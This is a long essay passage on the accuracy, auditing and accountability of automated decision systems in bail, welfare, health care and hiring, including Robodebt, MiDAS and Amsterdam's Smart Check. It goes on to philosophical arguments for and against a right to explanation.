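It is often fair to judge a system by whether it makes fewer or less serious mistakes than the people who would otherwise decide. COMPAS's accuracy of 65% looks poor, but the alternative is usually a judge working without the tool, who also makes mistakes and for whom nobody publishes an error rate. Likewise, if a benefits agency abandons its fraud detector, its staff will choose whom to investigate.

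Comparing an algorithm's track record with that of judges is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Judges may also have good reasons for a decision that are unrelated to predicted risk. And a judge who jails more people will see fewer new offences without being any better at prediction, so a comparison should hold the number of releases constant.

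Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues addressed these problems in a 2018 study of bail decisions. By law, the judges they studied could consider only whether defendants would flee or be arrested again. Cases went to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others, so the researchers could use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how similar defendants in jail would have behaved if released. The study used "crime" mainly to mean missed court dates. In the researchers' simulation, a machine learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

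Dyevre and Shahvaroughi highlight the study's finding that judges often released high-risk people facing minor charges and jailed low-risk people facing serious ones. Strict judges jailed more people from across the whole range of risk, not just more of the riskiest. A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their usual habits consistently.

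Later research is less favourable to algorithms. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes. Letting a model decide in the situations where they made those mistakes improved decisions, but whether it should replace judges in every case depended on how one weighs unnecessary detention against missed court dates.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based tool that uses age and criminal history. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation in each of 1,891 cases. The judge agreed with the tool slightly more often after seeing its recommendation, but made no fewer mistakes. They also calculated the range within which the tool's own error rate must lie.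 The tool would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it. A large language model they tried also did worse than the judge.

The trial doesn't refute the 2018 study. The trial tested a simple tool in use, while the study simulated a complex model built for the purpose, and the places and judges also differed. But an institution can't justify its own system by citing research showing that algorithms outperform people.

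Averages can also hide large differences between human decision-makers. In a 2025 study of 62 judges by Victoria Angelova and colleagues, some judges improved on the algorithm when they overrode it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances, which the algorithm didn't consider. Less successful judges tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was a poor predictor of how those people would behave. Someone with unusual circumstances might do better with a judge from the first group than with the algorithm, and worse with one from the second.

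In a newer medical comparison, the second Epic model typically flagged the sepsis cases it caught 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the earlier alerts saved lives.

### A record that one person could use

The loan applicant would need to know which cases the default rate in the record letter covers before she could judge what it means for her. The bank should state whether it chose the 1,000 borrowers at random or made exceptions for them, and how it estimated what refused applicants would have done.

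She would also need figures for borrowers like her, and the uncertainty in those figures. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 had credit histories as short as hers and 6 of them defaulted. Their default rate is 10%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be as low as 4% or as high as 20%. If the bank had only five such borrowers, it would be more honest for the bank to say that it has no useful record for people like her.

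The default rate covers only one type of error, loans that the bank approves and borrowers don't repay. Applicants have more reason to care how often the bank refuses people who would have repaid, and whether this happens more often to some groups than to others. An agency would similarly have to publish how many honest claimants it flags, and how its staff performed before it had the system.

The figures should include the dates of the decisions and of the latest version of the software. Huang and Grote mention model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model's performance and the choices behind it. These could contain most of this information if the institution kept them up to date.

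Finally, she would need to know who checked the record and whether they were independent. ProPublica cites a 2013 review of 19 risk tools, which found that most had been tested in only one or two American studies, frequently by the people who developed the tool. Epic's figures for its second sepsis model turned out to be sound, but the outside researchers cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as their source for them, and a patient could hardly have looked that up.

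## What audits and inquiries found in deployed systems

Inquiries into failed systems can show how long a fault lasted and what exposed it. The faults they have found range from an error in a single step of arithmetic to a well-tested model that predicted the wrong thing.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The benefit a person could claim depended on her income in each fortnight. The tax office's data often showed only what an employer had paid her over a longer period, sometimes a whole year, so the Department of Human Services divided the total evenly among the fortnights. If the average was too high for the benefit she had received, the software raised a debt unless she provided other evidence.

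Suppose a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and claims $550 in each, then finds a job and earns $2,000 in each of the next 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight, so she has claimed correctly. But the system averages her $26,000 pay over all 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, she would have been entitled to only $100 a fortnight while she was out of work. The system therefore demands that she repay $450 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total, and can add a 10% penalty.

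In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court of Australia (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people went without food and some died by suicide, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 claimants share A$475 million under the settlement, and the Robodebt scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

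The Robodebt calculation was simple enough for anyone to follow, but the debt notices did not explain it, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Some people confirmed their annual pay online without any warning that the department would average it. If the department had explained in its letters that it assumed equal earnings in every fortnight, many people would probably have seen the mistake at once. They would still have needed to prove it, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

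Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, but the proposal that went to the cabinet did not mention averaging. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many wrong debts, and the department's figures showed that 76% of the people who had been through the online system, 99,404 in all, had debts based on averages.

An outside review then helped keep the scheme going. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the debts the system raised were accurate given the information it had. The software applied its rules, but the rules gave wrong results for people with irregular earnings, much as a correctly calculated score in Houston could misjudge a teacher. Ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Australia's corruption watchdog has since found that a senior official acted corruptly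 by misleading the Ombudsman during the investigation, according to SBS News.

Some people contested their debts, and members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in a number of cases that averaged pay alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's pay. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn about them.

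Two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first person's debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. Before the department settled the second case, the government's most senior legal adviser told it that income averages could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November 2019, more than four years after the Robodebt pilots began, this legal argument led the department to stop relying on averages alone, which ended the scheme.

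The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of containing errors. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an official had to review high-risk applications but did not learn why the model had flagged them. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the authorities treated dual nationality as a risk factor.

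The model only selected people for scrutiny, and much of the harm came from what officials did next. The Associated Press reports that an innocent administrative error could set off a fraud investigation. Officials could then reclaim a family's whole allowance for the year over a small mistake. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports that a witness at a hearing that year insisted these "were not automated decisions" and that someone had made them on purpose.

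Estimates of the number of victims have grown. Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021) gives the first parliamentary inquiry's figure of around 10,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Later accounts put the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000. The National Ombudsman had publicly warned about the government's harsh fraud policy since 2010, with little effect. Journalists, a lawyer for some of the families and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. The inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. DutchNews.nl (2020) adds that the inquiry criticised parliament and the judges too, so even parents who went to court could not count on help.

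If the tax authority had told parents exactly what was wrong with their paperwork, some could have supplied a missing signature or receipt. But a letter to one family would probably not have revealed the role of nationality. Evidence of accuracy could also have been misleading. A model that correctly identified incomplete forms would have had a good accuracy record, but an incomplete form is poor evidence of fraud and does not justify ruining a family.

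### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, to detect fraudulent benefit claims. MiDAS could issue accusations and penalties without any official looking at the case. In a lawsuit that reached a federal appeals court, claimants said it had sent questionnaires without stating why the agency suspected them, and had treated failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. They also said it had spread some people's pay evenly over several months, as Robodebt did.

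The agency started requiring trained staff to review all potential fraud cases in August 2015, before it had established how many of its earlier findings were wrong. Local reporters had covered the story, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress, pressed for a review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state rechecked 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of those, or 93%. A random check of 50 such cases would probably have found about 47 mistakes, so the agency could have discovered the problem within weeks.

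The error rate was lower when staff were involved, but still very high. FOX 17's *Michigan reviews, overturns more unemployment fraud cases* (2017) reports on a later batch of cases in which employees had played some part. By May 2017, the agency had reversed about 44% of those it had reviewed. Employees may have handled different types of cases from the computer, so comparing this figure with the one for computer-only decisions doesn't show exactly how much human review helped.

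By August 2017, almost four years after MiDAS started, the state had reviewed more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that these cases involved people who had not appealed. An agency that judged MiDAS by its successful appeals would have missed all these errors. The right to contest a decision also did not help the tens of thousands of innocent people who did not use it.

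The review showed that an accusation from MiDAS was unreliable evidence of fraud. The review could not identify which of the agency's rules had caused the mistakes, because that required examining how the system worked.

### A health score that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nurses, appointments and help with managing illness. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used score at a large teaching hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically considered anyone with a score in the top 3% for its programme.

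The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, so a conventional calibration test would have shown little wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared patients' health and found that, at the threshold for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

Suppose two women are equally ill with diabetes and heart disease. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $9,000 a year. The other can't easily take time off work or doesn't trust her doctors, and her care costs $5,000. A score that predicts both amounts correctly will put the first woman ahead of the second in the queue for help. The algorithm in the study did not use race, but care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic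 illnesses.

The study estimated that if the programme had put the sickest patients first, the proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. It did not count how many patients lost out. The developer confirmed the disparity in its own national data. A version it developed with the researchers, which predicted a mixture of health and cost, reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%.

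An explanation right would have done little for these patients. Many would not have known that they had been passed over for a programme because of a score, and nobody sent them a refusal they could question. Knowing that the score predicted costs would have been more useful than reasons for one patient's score, at least to a doctor or researcher who could see why cost was a bad substitute for illness. The researchers who studied the system knew what the score predicted, and they also had the health records needed to measure the consequences.

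### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid such failures when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts, excluded nationality and gender from the data, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model, trained on 3,400 past investigations, scored each application on 15 factors, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits.

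The city asked a council of welfare recipients and their advocates for advice. Its members objected to using age as a risk factor, and the developers removed it. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project because it considered the intrusion disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The members needed to know only which data the model used to raise both objections, and they did so before anyone had measured its performance.

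In its first test on recent applications, the model was biased against people without Dutch citizenship by the city's chosen measure, the share of each group whom it wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
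| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the last measure, the model was less favourable to Dutch applicants. The same conflict between fairness standards arose over COMPAS. The developers gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less. This almost closed the gap between people with Western and non-Western nationalities on the city's measure, but widened the gap between full-time parents and people without children on another measure.

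In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. A gap like this can be due to chance in such a small pilot. If the model wrongly flagged 49 of 800 women and 40 of 800 men, for example, the rate for women would be about 22% higher, but a difference at least that large would occur about a third of the time even if the model treated both groups alike.

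Accounts of the pilot differ on how well the model performed. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved one. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to resolve, partly because the sources also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot.

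The alderman responsible stopped Smart Check in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city had spent roughly €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Applications went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had also tested and found biased against women and Dutch nationals. It is unclear which method was worse, so dropping Smart Check did not necessarily make the process fairer.

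The city found the bias by counting the model's mistakes, and found it early because it had decided to look before expanding the system.

### Systems without a record

Many public bodies have not collected this kind of evidence. In April 2025 New York State's comptroller published an audit of four state agencies' use of AI. According to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*, the agencies ran prisons, roads, driver licensing and services for older people, and used AI to monitor inmates and detect licence fraud, among other tasks. The state had no inventory of its AI systems. Public Personnel Law (2025) reports that the comptroller also found too little central guidance and oversight to check that the systems were reliable and accurate.

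The audit found that the state could not show that these systems worked, though it did not establish that any of them made bad decisions or harmed anyone. A person affected by one of them would have trouble getting either an explanation or a track record, because the state had no list of its systems and would struggle to tell her which one to ask about.

New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithms, and the latest was its longest yet. But the city relies on agencies to report their own systems, according to a 2026 audit by the same comptroller, described in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). An outsider can't tell from a longer list whether agencies are using more algorithms or just reporting more.

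### New York City's required bias audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that screens job applicants or employees. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, must publish a summary of the results, and must notify candidates at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, but it doesn't set a minimum ratio or require anyone to test whether the software identifies good employees. Software that picked candidates at random would do well in such an audit, given enough candidates.

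Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found published audit results from only five companies in the first months of enforcement. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does.

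DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible ones. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% went to the wrong place.

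100 Percent Bronx (2025) reports that the department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its software nor published an audit. Candidates can't complain about software they don't know about, so employers who disclose the least run the lowest risk. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement (*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

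These findings show that a duty to audit achieves little if nobody checks who is covered. They are weaker evidence about the audits themselves, because few have been made public. Amsterdam's comparisons between groups were similar to those Local Law 144 requires, and they influenced a decision because the city had made fairness a condition for continuing.

### Comparing the cases

Scandals are a poor sample of automated systems. Journalists and parliaments tend to investigate when many people have suffered, and Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that earlier reporting, including its own, covered the worst cases. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases because there is no count of the systems that work acceptably, and New York State did not have a list of its own automated systems.

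Successes of either safeguard also leave little public record. If a loan applicant reads her refusal letter, notices a stranger's debt and has it removed, there is no inquiry. If an agency tests a model, finds that it performs badly and never uses it, there may be no public document. Smart Check is an exception because Amsterdam gave reporters the system's code and test results.

Hindsight can also make a safeguard seem more effective than it would have been. A clear letter might not have exposed Robodebt, for example, because some people had moved and never received their letters. The table therefore uses "inferred" to mark judgments about what a safeguard would probably have revealed. The other entries describe what happened.

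| System | What exposed the problem | Individual reasons | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Complaints, press reports, tribunal rulings and court cases | The notices gave none. Inferred: many people would have spotted the averaging, but not all could have proved their earnings. | The department did not properly evaluate its pilots. Inferred: a comparison with payslips would have revealed the errors, but a check against the system's own rules would not. |
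| Dutch childcare benefits | Ombudsman's warnings, journalists, a lawyer and parliament | Inferred: parents could have corrected small mistakes, but would not have learned about the role of nationality. | Inferred: a comparison between groups would have revealed unequal treatment. Overall accuracy would not have shown that the penalties were excessive. |
| MiDAS | Lawsuits, reporters and the state's review | Inferred: more people would have appealed if they had known why the agency suspected them. | The review found that 93% of the first 22,427 findings were wrong, but only after the harm was done. |
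| Health-care risk score | Researchers with access to health records | Inferred: almost nothing, because patients received no decision to question. | Tests against costs looked good. A test against illness revealed the disparity. |
| Smart Check | The city's own tests | The model showed which data led to a flag, but this did not reveal the bias. | Tests found bias in opposite directions before and during the pilot. |
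| Hiring software in New York City | State auditors, who examined the city's enforcement | The law does not require reasons for a rejection. | Published audits compare selection rates but not accuracy, and few employers had published one. |

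## Whether an accurate decision still owes the person reasons

Robodebt and MiDAS made so many mistakes that people could object to them without deciding whether reasons matter for their own sake. An accurate system is a harder case. Suppose independent auditors have found that the bank's scoring system makes fewer mistakes than any alternative, including experienced loan officers. Reasons could still help some of the people it misjudges. But if the system is right about this applicant, and she would have defaulted, it is less obvious why the bank owes her more than a refusal.

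### Informed self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) gives an influential argument that people are entitled to reasons for decisions made about them. She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. To count as a right, such a limit must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It must also do so better than the alternatives, without imposing a burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

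The interest she has in mind is informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and pursue them within the rules. People need a say in what the rules are. They need to understand the rules to plan, for example when they spend years qualifying for a job. They also need to be able to hold decision-makers accountable for mistakes and unfairness, partly because long-term planning makes little sense if nobody will correct an error at the end.

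Accountability is the only purpose of an explanation that depends on something having gone wrong. An applicant whom the bank correctly refuses still needs to know how to qualify next time, and she may want to argue that no bank should count length of residence at all. A lower error rate doesn't help her with either.

Vredenburgh limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, either because they can coerce people or because they distribute important goods. She begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. He can't defend himself, and he couldn't have obeyed rules he didn't know. He could still complain that he didn't know the rules even if the court were always right about who had broken them.

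It is less clear why people need explanations and not just evidence that something is wrong. Kyle Behm, the applicant with bipolar disorder, never received an explanation for his rejections in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on the personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. So one could argue that this evidence was enough without an explanation.

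Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a father who is a lawyer. A woman who learns that she lost a job because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer used the score to measure trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful whether credit scores measure this. She can challenge the employer's reasoning only if she knows what it was.

Institutions should therefore disclose their rules and the main reasons for them. To plan, people also need to know what generally causes the result that a rule rewards, such as repaying a loan. An applicant needs the rule as well, because she could become a more reliable borrower in ways that don't raise her score because the bank's system doesn't register them. For very complex systems, Vredenburgh accepts that the stated rule may be a simplified and somewhat inaccurate version of what the system does. This is a considerable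 concession, since an approximation that fits most applicants may be wrong about a particular one.

Vredenburgh also has to show that giving explanations isn't too burdensome. A simple explanation may be too crude to use, a detailed one may be too hard to understand, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. She proposes giving people a general description of the rules and free access to experts who can help them use it. When Indiana automated part of its welfare system, people received notices that they had failed to cooperate, but no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature or document was missing. An adviser who met many applicants like Behm could also notice a pattern that no single applicant could see. Vredenburgh doesn't estimate what such advisers would cost, but she points out that British employment guidance and American credit law already require reasons,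 so institutions can evidently afford to give some.

### Legitimate power and proper consideration

Explanations may also matter because they help show whether the decision-maker had the right to decide. Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that power is justified only when it produces good results, follows proper procedures, and is held by people with the authority to use it. In a democracy, that authority comes from the public, who can't tell whether officials have stayed within it unless someone can explain how those officials make decisions.

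Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 residents at random as litter constables. The system works in secret and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a man to pick up litter. She may be telling the truth about her appointment, but neither he nor any bystander can confirm it, and Lazar doubts that her order gives him any reason to obey.

Lazar argues that accuracy does not make up for this. People have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, simply because he is a dictator. Lazar also compares a community that relies on opaque predictions to someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. That person has less control over her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison is slightly misleading for a well-tested system, whose success is not luck, but people who rely on one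 may still not know what they are endorsing.

This argument supports a public account of the system more directly than an explanation to each person. Lazar thinks institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and sometimes only to its representatives, for instance when publicity would let people game the system. The argument also applies less fully to a private company such as a bank. Lazar allows that some procedural standards may not apply to private companies, because they usually act only with citizens' permission, whereas a government acts in its citizens' name.

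Even the theory of legitimacy behind Lazar's argument is open to dispute. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) agrees that theorists often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, fairness or efficiency. But it also examines consent, public reason and the democratic authorisation Lazar relies on, and concludes that the prevailing philosophical understanding of legitimacy doesn't suit automated decisions well either.

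Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that using opaque systems can violate the "duties of consideration" that decision-makers owe individuals. These duties concern both what decision-makers know and how they act. For example, a loan officer who adopts a score without knowing what went into it may be unable to say whether anyone gave the applicant's circumstances proper weight. On this view, he could wrong her even if the score is correct.

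In a 2025 paper, *The right to justification*, the philosopher Dishaw also looks for a deeper basis than self-advocacy. According to Huang and Grote, he holds that an institution must give its reasons for the particular decision. On this view, a general account of its rules would not be enough.

It matters whether these reasons explain the decision or justify it. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) define an explanation as a description of how a decision was made and a justification as reasons meant to make it acceptable. A lender explains a refusal by saying "Your card balances lowered your score" and tries to justify it by saying "We would lose money by lending to people with balances this high." In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves people better than transparency about the algorithm.

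That would suit an accurate but opaque system, since someone could give good reasons for a correct result without knowing how the system reached it. Lazar objects that such reasons show only whether the result was acceptable. The bank could send the applicant a sound argument about her card balances even though its system had used her postcode.

### Objections to a moral right to explanation

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be valuable but doubts that people have a right to them. One practical problem is that, for many complex systems, nobody may be able to identify reliably which factors made the difference to a decision. Even if an ideal observer could find them in principle, that wouldn't help the applicant, who needs information she can use.

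Her second objection concerns the kind of explanation people want. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that her short loan history made the difference. The applicant may also want to know why loan history counts. It might indicate how responsibly she uses credit, or it might merely correlate with wealth, which would make the rule less fair. Answering her requires a reason for using loan history. Taylor thinks that asking an automated system for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained. The institution does have reasons, but often keeps them secret.

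The obvious reply is to ask the bank, whose staff can explain the choices they made. Like Koskinen's objection, this reply is weaker for patterns the system learned by itself, because the most honest explanation for using those patterns may be that they predicted defaults in the past.

Taylor's third objection is that people would be demanding far more scrutiny than anyone ever applied to actuaries or bank managers. She doesn't think this is decisive, since some industries may need an overhaul, but it makes a right to explanation harder to justify. Credit is a partial exception, since American lenders have long had to give reasons, but a reason like "length of residence" leaves out much of what Taylor's applicant wants to know.

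Taylor would judge automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or produces racist sentences, that is enough to condemn it, however it works internally. She admits she hasn't worked out how well information about outcomes would protect individual autonomy. Such information would probably do little for the correctly refused applicant, who could learn that the bank treats people fairly overall and still not know how to get a loan.

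Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, go further and deny that such a right exists in most cases. They consider it superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to achieve what its supporters want, depending on the version of the right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. For instance, a central bank that relies on an economic model to raise interest rates doesn't explain its decision individually to every household whose mortgage becomes more expensive.

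Unlike a central bank's policy, which applies to everyone, a loan decision is about one person's file. The applicant may know that a debt on her file belongs to someone else, whereas a household knows nothing about itself that would show the central bank to be wrong.

Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right. The record of failed systems gives them some support. A small random check would have exposed MiDAS without any letters of explanation, and Aisha's bank could have found its mistake by asking her to confirm her data. Yaojun's case is harder for them, because only he knew that his blood disorder made the usual pattern irrelevant. Nobody has counted the people in his position, so the claim that they are rare is hard to test.

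Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo doubt that laypeople could use the explanations they got. In a 2025 paper that Huang and Grote summarise, they argue that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes both statistical skills and knowledge of the field. They prefer a system like the one for medicines, with independent institutions establishing that a model is safe. The experiments in which explanations made people trust bad models give their doubt some support.

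Vredenburgh's free experts are one answer to this. Grote himself, writing with Huang, objects that testing by institutions alone leaves out individual agency, and that the proposals by Taylor and by Karlan and Kugelberg do too. Even with medicines, a patient can tell her doctor about an allergy before she takes an approved drug.

### Do machines face a double standard?

People who demand explanations from machines may be asking for something they don't get from each other. In 2019 John Zerilli and three colleagues argued that critics of algorithms often overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer may sincerely say he refused someone because of her debts when her accent influenced him. He can't observe how his own brain works, and the reasons he gives may be a story he constructed afterwards. Zerilli and his colleagues suggest explaining algorithms in roughly the terms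 people use to explain each other, without expecting a full account of the mechanism.

This is a good reason not to demand to see every weight in a neural network. But Lazar replies that institutions can explain their decisions without examining anyone's mind. They explain which procedure they followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike and who had the authority to decide. An agency could answer these questions about an algorithm too, so asking them is not a double standard.

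Human officials also differ from software in that they can be questioned and disciplined after a decision. A claimant can ask an official what he meant, point out a fact he overlooked and see whether he can answer. A court can question him under oath, and his employer can discipline him. None of this guarantees an honest explanation, but it makes a false one harder to maintain and riskier to give.

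An institution can partly close this gap by making a named person responsible for the system's decisions. That person must understand enough to answer questions, or she will only be able to repeat the score. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) concludes that institutions should avoid using AI in ways that leave people only checking its outputs. They may use even opaque systems in other roles, as long as people can still explain the decision.

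Machines should arguably also be held to a higher standard, because one scoring system can repeat the same mistake across a whole country, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the people he deals with. No single judge has as much reach as the head of the company behind COMPAS, who, Lazar notes, could influence decisions about defendants in many places by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness.

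### The gatecrasher puzzle

Sometimes an accurate judgment seems to be the wrong kind of basis for a decision. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen introduced a well-known example in the 1970s. In a more extreme version, 1,000 people watch a show but only one of them has bought a ticket. The organisers pick a spectator at random and ask a court to fine her. The probability that she is a gatecrasher is 99.9%, but the organisers have no other evidence, and she has no way to prove that she paid.

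Most people think the court should not fine her. Yet many would accept a fine if a witness who is right 90% of the time said he saw her climb the fence. Fining 1,000 people on the word of such witnesses would punish about 100 innocent people, while fining all 1,000 spectators would punish only one. So the objection to the fine can't simply be that it is likely to be a mistake.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the missing element is a suitable causal connection. If the witness is right that he saw the woman climb the fence, her climbing it caused his testimony. The low ticket sales have no such connection to her in particular. But if she did sneak in, she helped bring the number of gatecrashers to 999, so Thomson's view needs an account of which causal connections are close enough.

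In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test, which they call sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different if the accusation had been false. If the woman had bought a ticket, the witness would probably not have said that she climbed the fence. But the number of gatecrashers would still have been 998 out of 1,000, and the organisers would have had almost the same case against her.

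They connect this with people's incentives to obey the law. Suppose a ticket costs $20 and the fine for sneaking in is $100. If courts fine every spectator whenever nearly everyone has sneaked in, a person who expects a crowd of gatecrashers will pay $120 if she buys a ticket and $100 if she doesn't, so the fine no longer gives her a reason to buy one. This explains why insensitive evidence is a bad basis for penalties, but it is less clear whether the argument captures the unfairness to the one person who paid.

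A fraud detector would raise the same problem if it identified people by their district, age and occupation. Even if 99% of those it flagged were cheating, an honest claimant with the same characteristics would look just as guilty. An undeclared payment into a claimant's bank account is better evidence, because it would not be there if she had declared all her income. Robodebt relied on the weaker kind of evidence, since averaging people's pay could make an honest person with irregular work look like a cheat.

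An agency can't tell from a 99% success rate whether its system uses evidence about the affected person or only about a group she belongs to. Someone has to find out what the system relied on, and she also needs to know this to object. An explanation can show that the agency has only evidence about the group, though it can't turn that into evidence about her.

Statistics are less troubling as a reason to look for better evidence. The organisers could ask all 1,000 spectators for their tickets, and an agency could ask a flagged claimant for her payslips. Such checks still burden innocent people, especially if officials stop payments while they investigate.

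The puzzle applies less clearly to credit scores. A default that hasn't happened yet can't have caused the evidence for it, although the same habits might lead to both a missed payment now and a default later. The bank also doesn't accuse an applicant of wrongdoing when it refuses her a loan. For this reason, many people accept that lenders and insurers use averages, but would object if a court used them to establish guilt.

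### Diagnoses, loans, punishments and benefits

The case for giving reasons is weakest when someone wants an accurate answer for her own benefit. A patient may sensibly prefer a diagnosis from a well-tested opaque system to a less reliable one that her doctor can explain, as London argued about medicines. Lazar accepts this when researchers can test the results, patients have grounds to trust their doctors and both want the same thing. These conditions don't always hold in medicine. When a hospital uses a score to ration places in a care programme, the patient wants a place and the hospital may want to save money. She has much the same need for reasons as a loan applicant.

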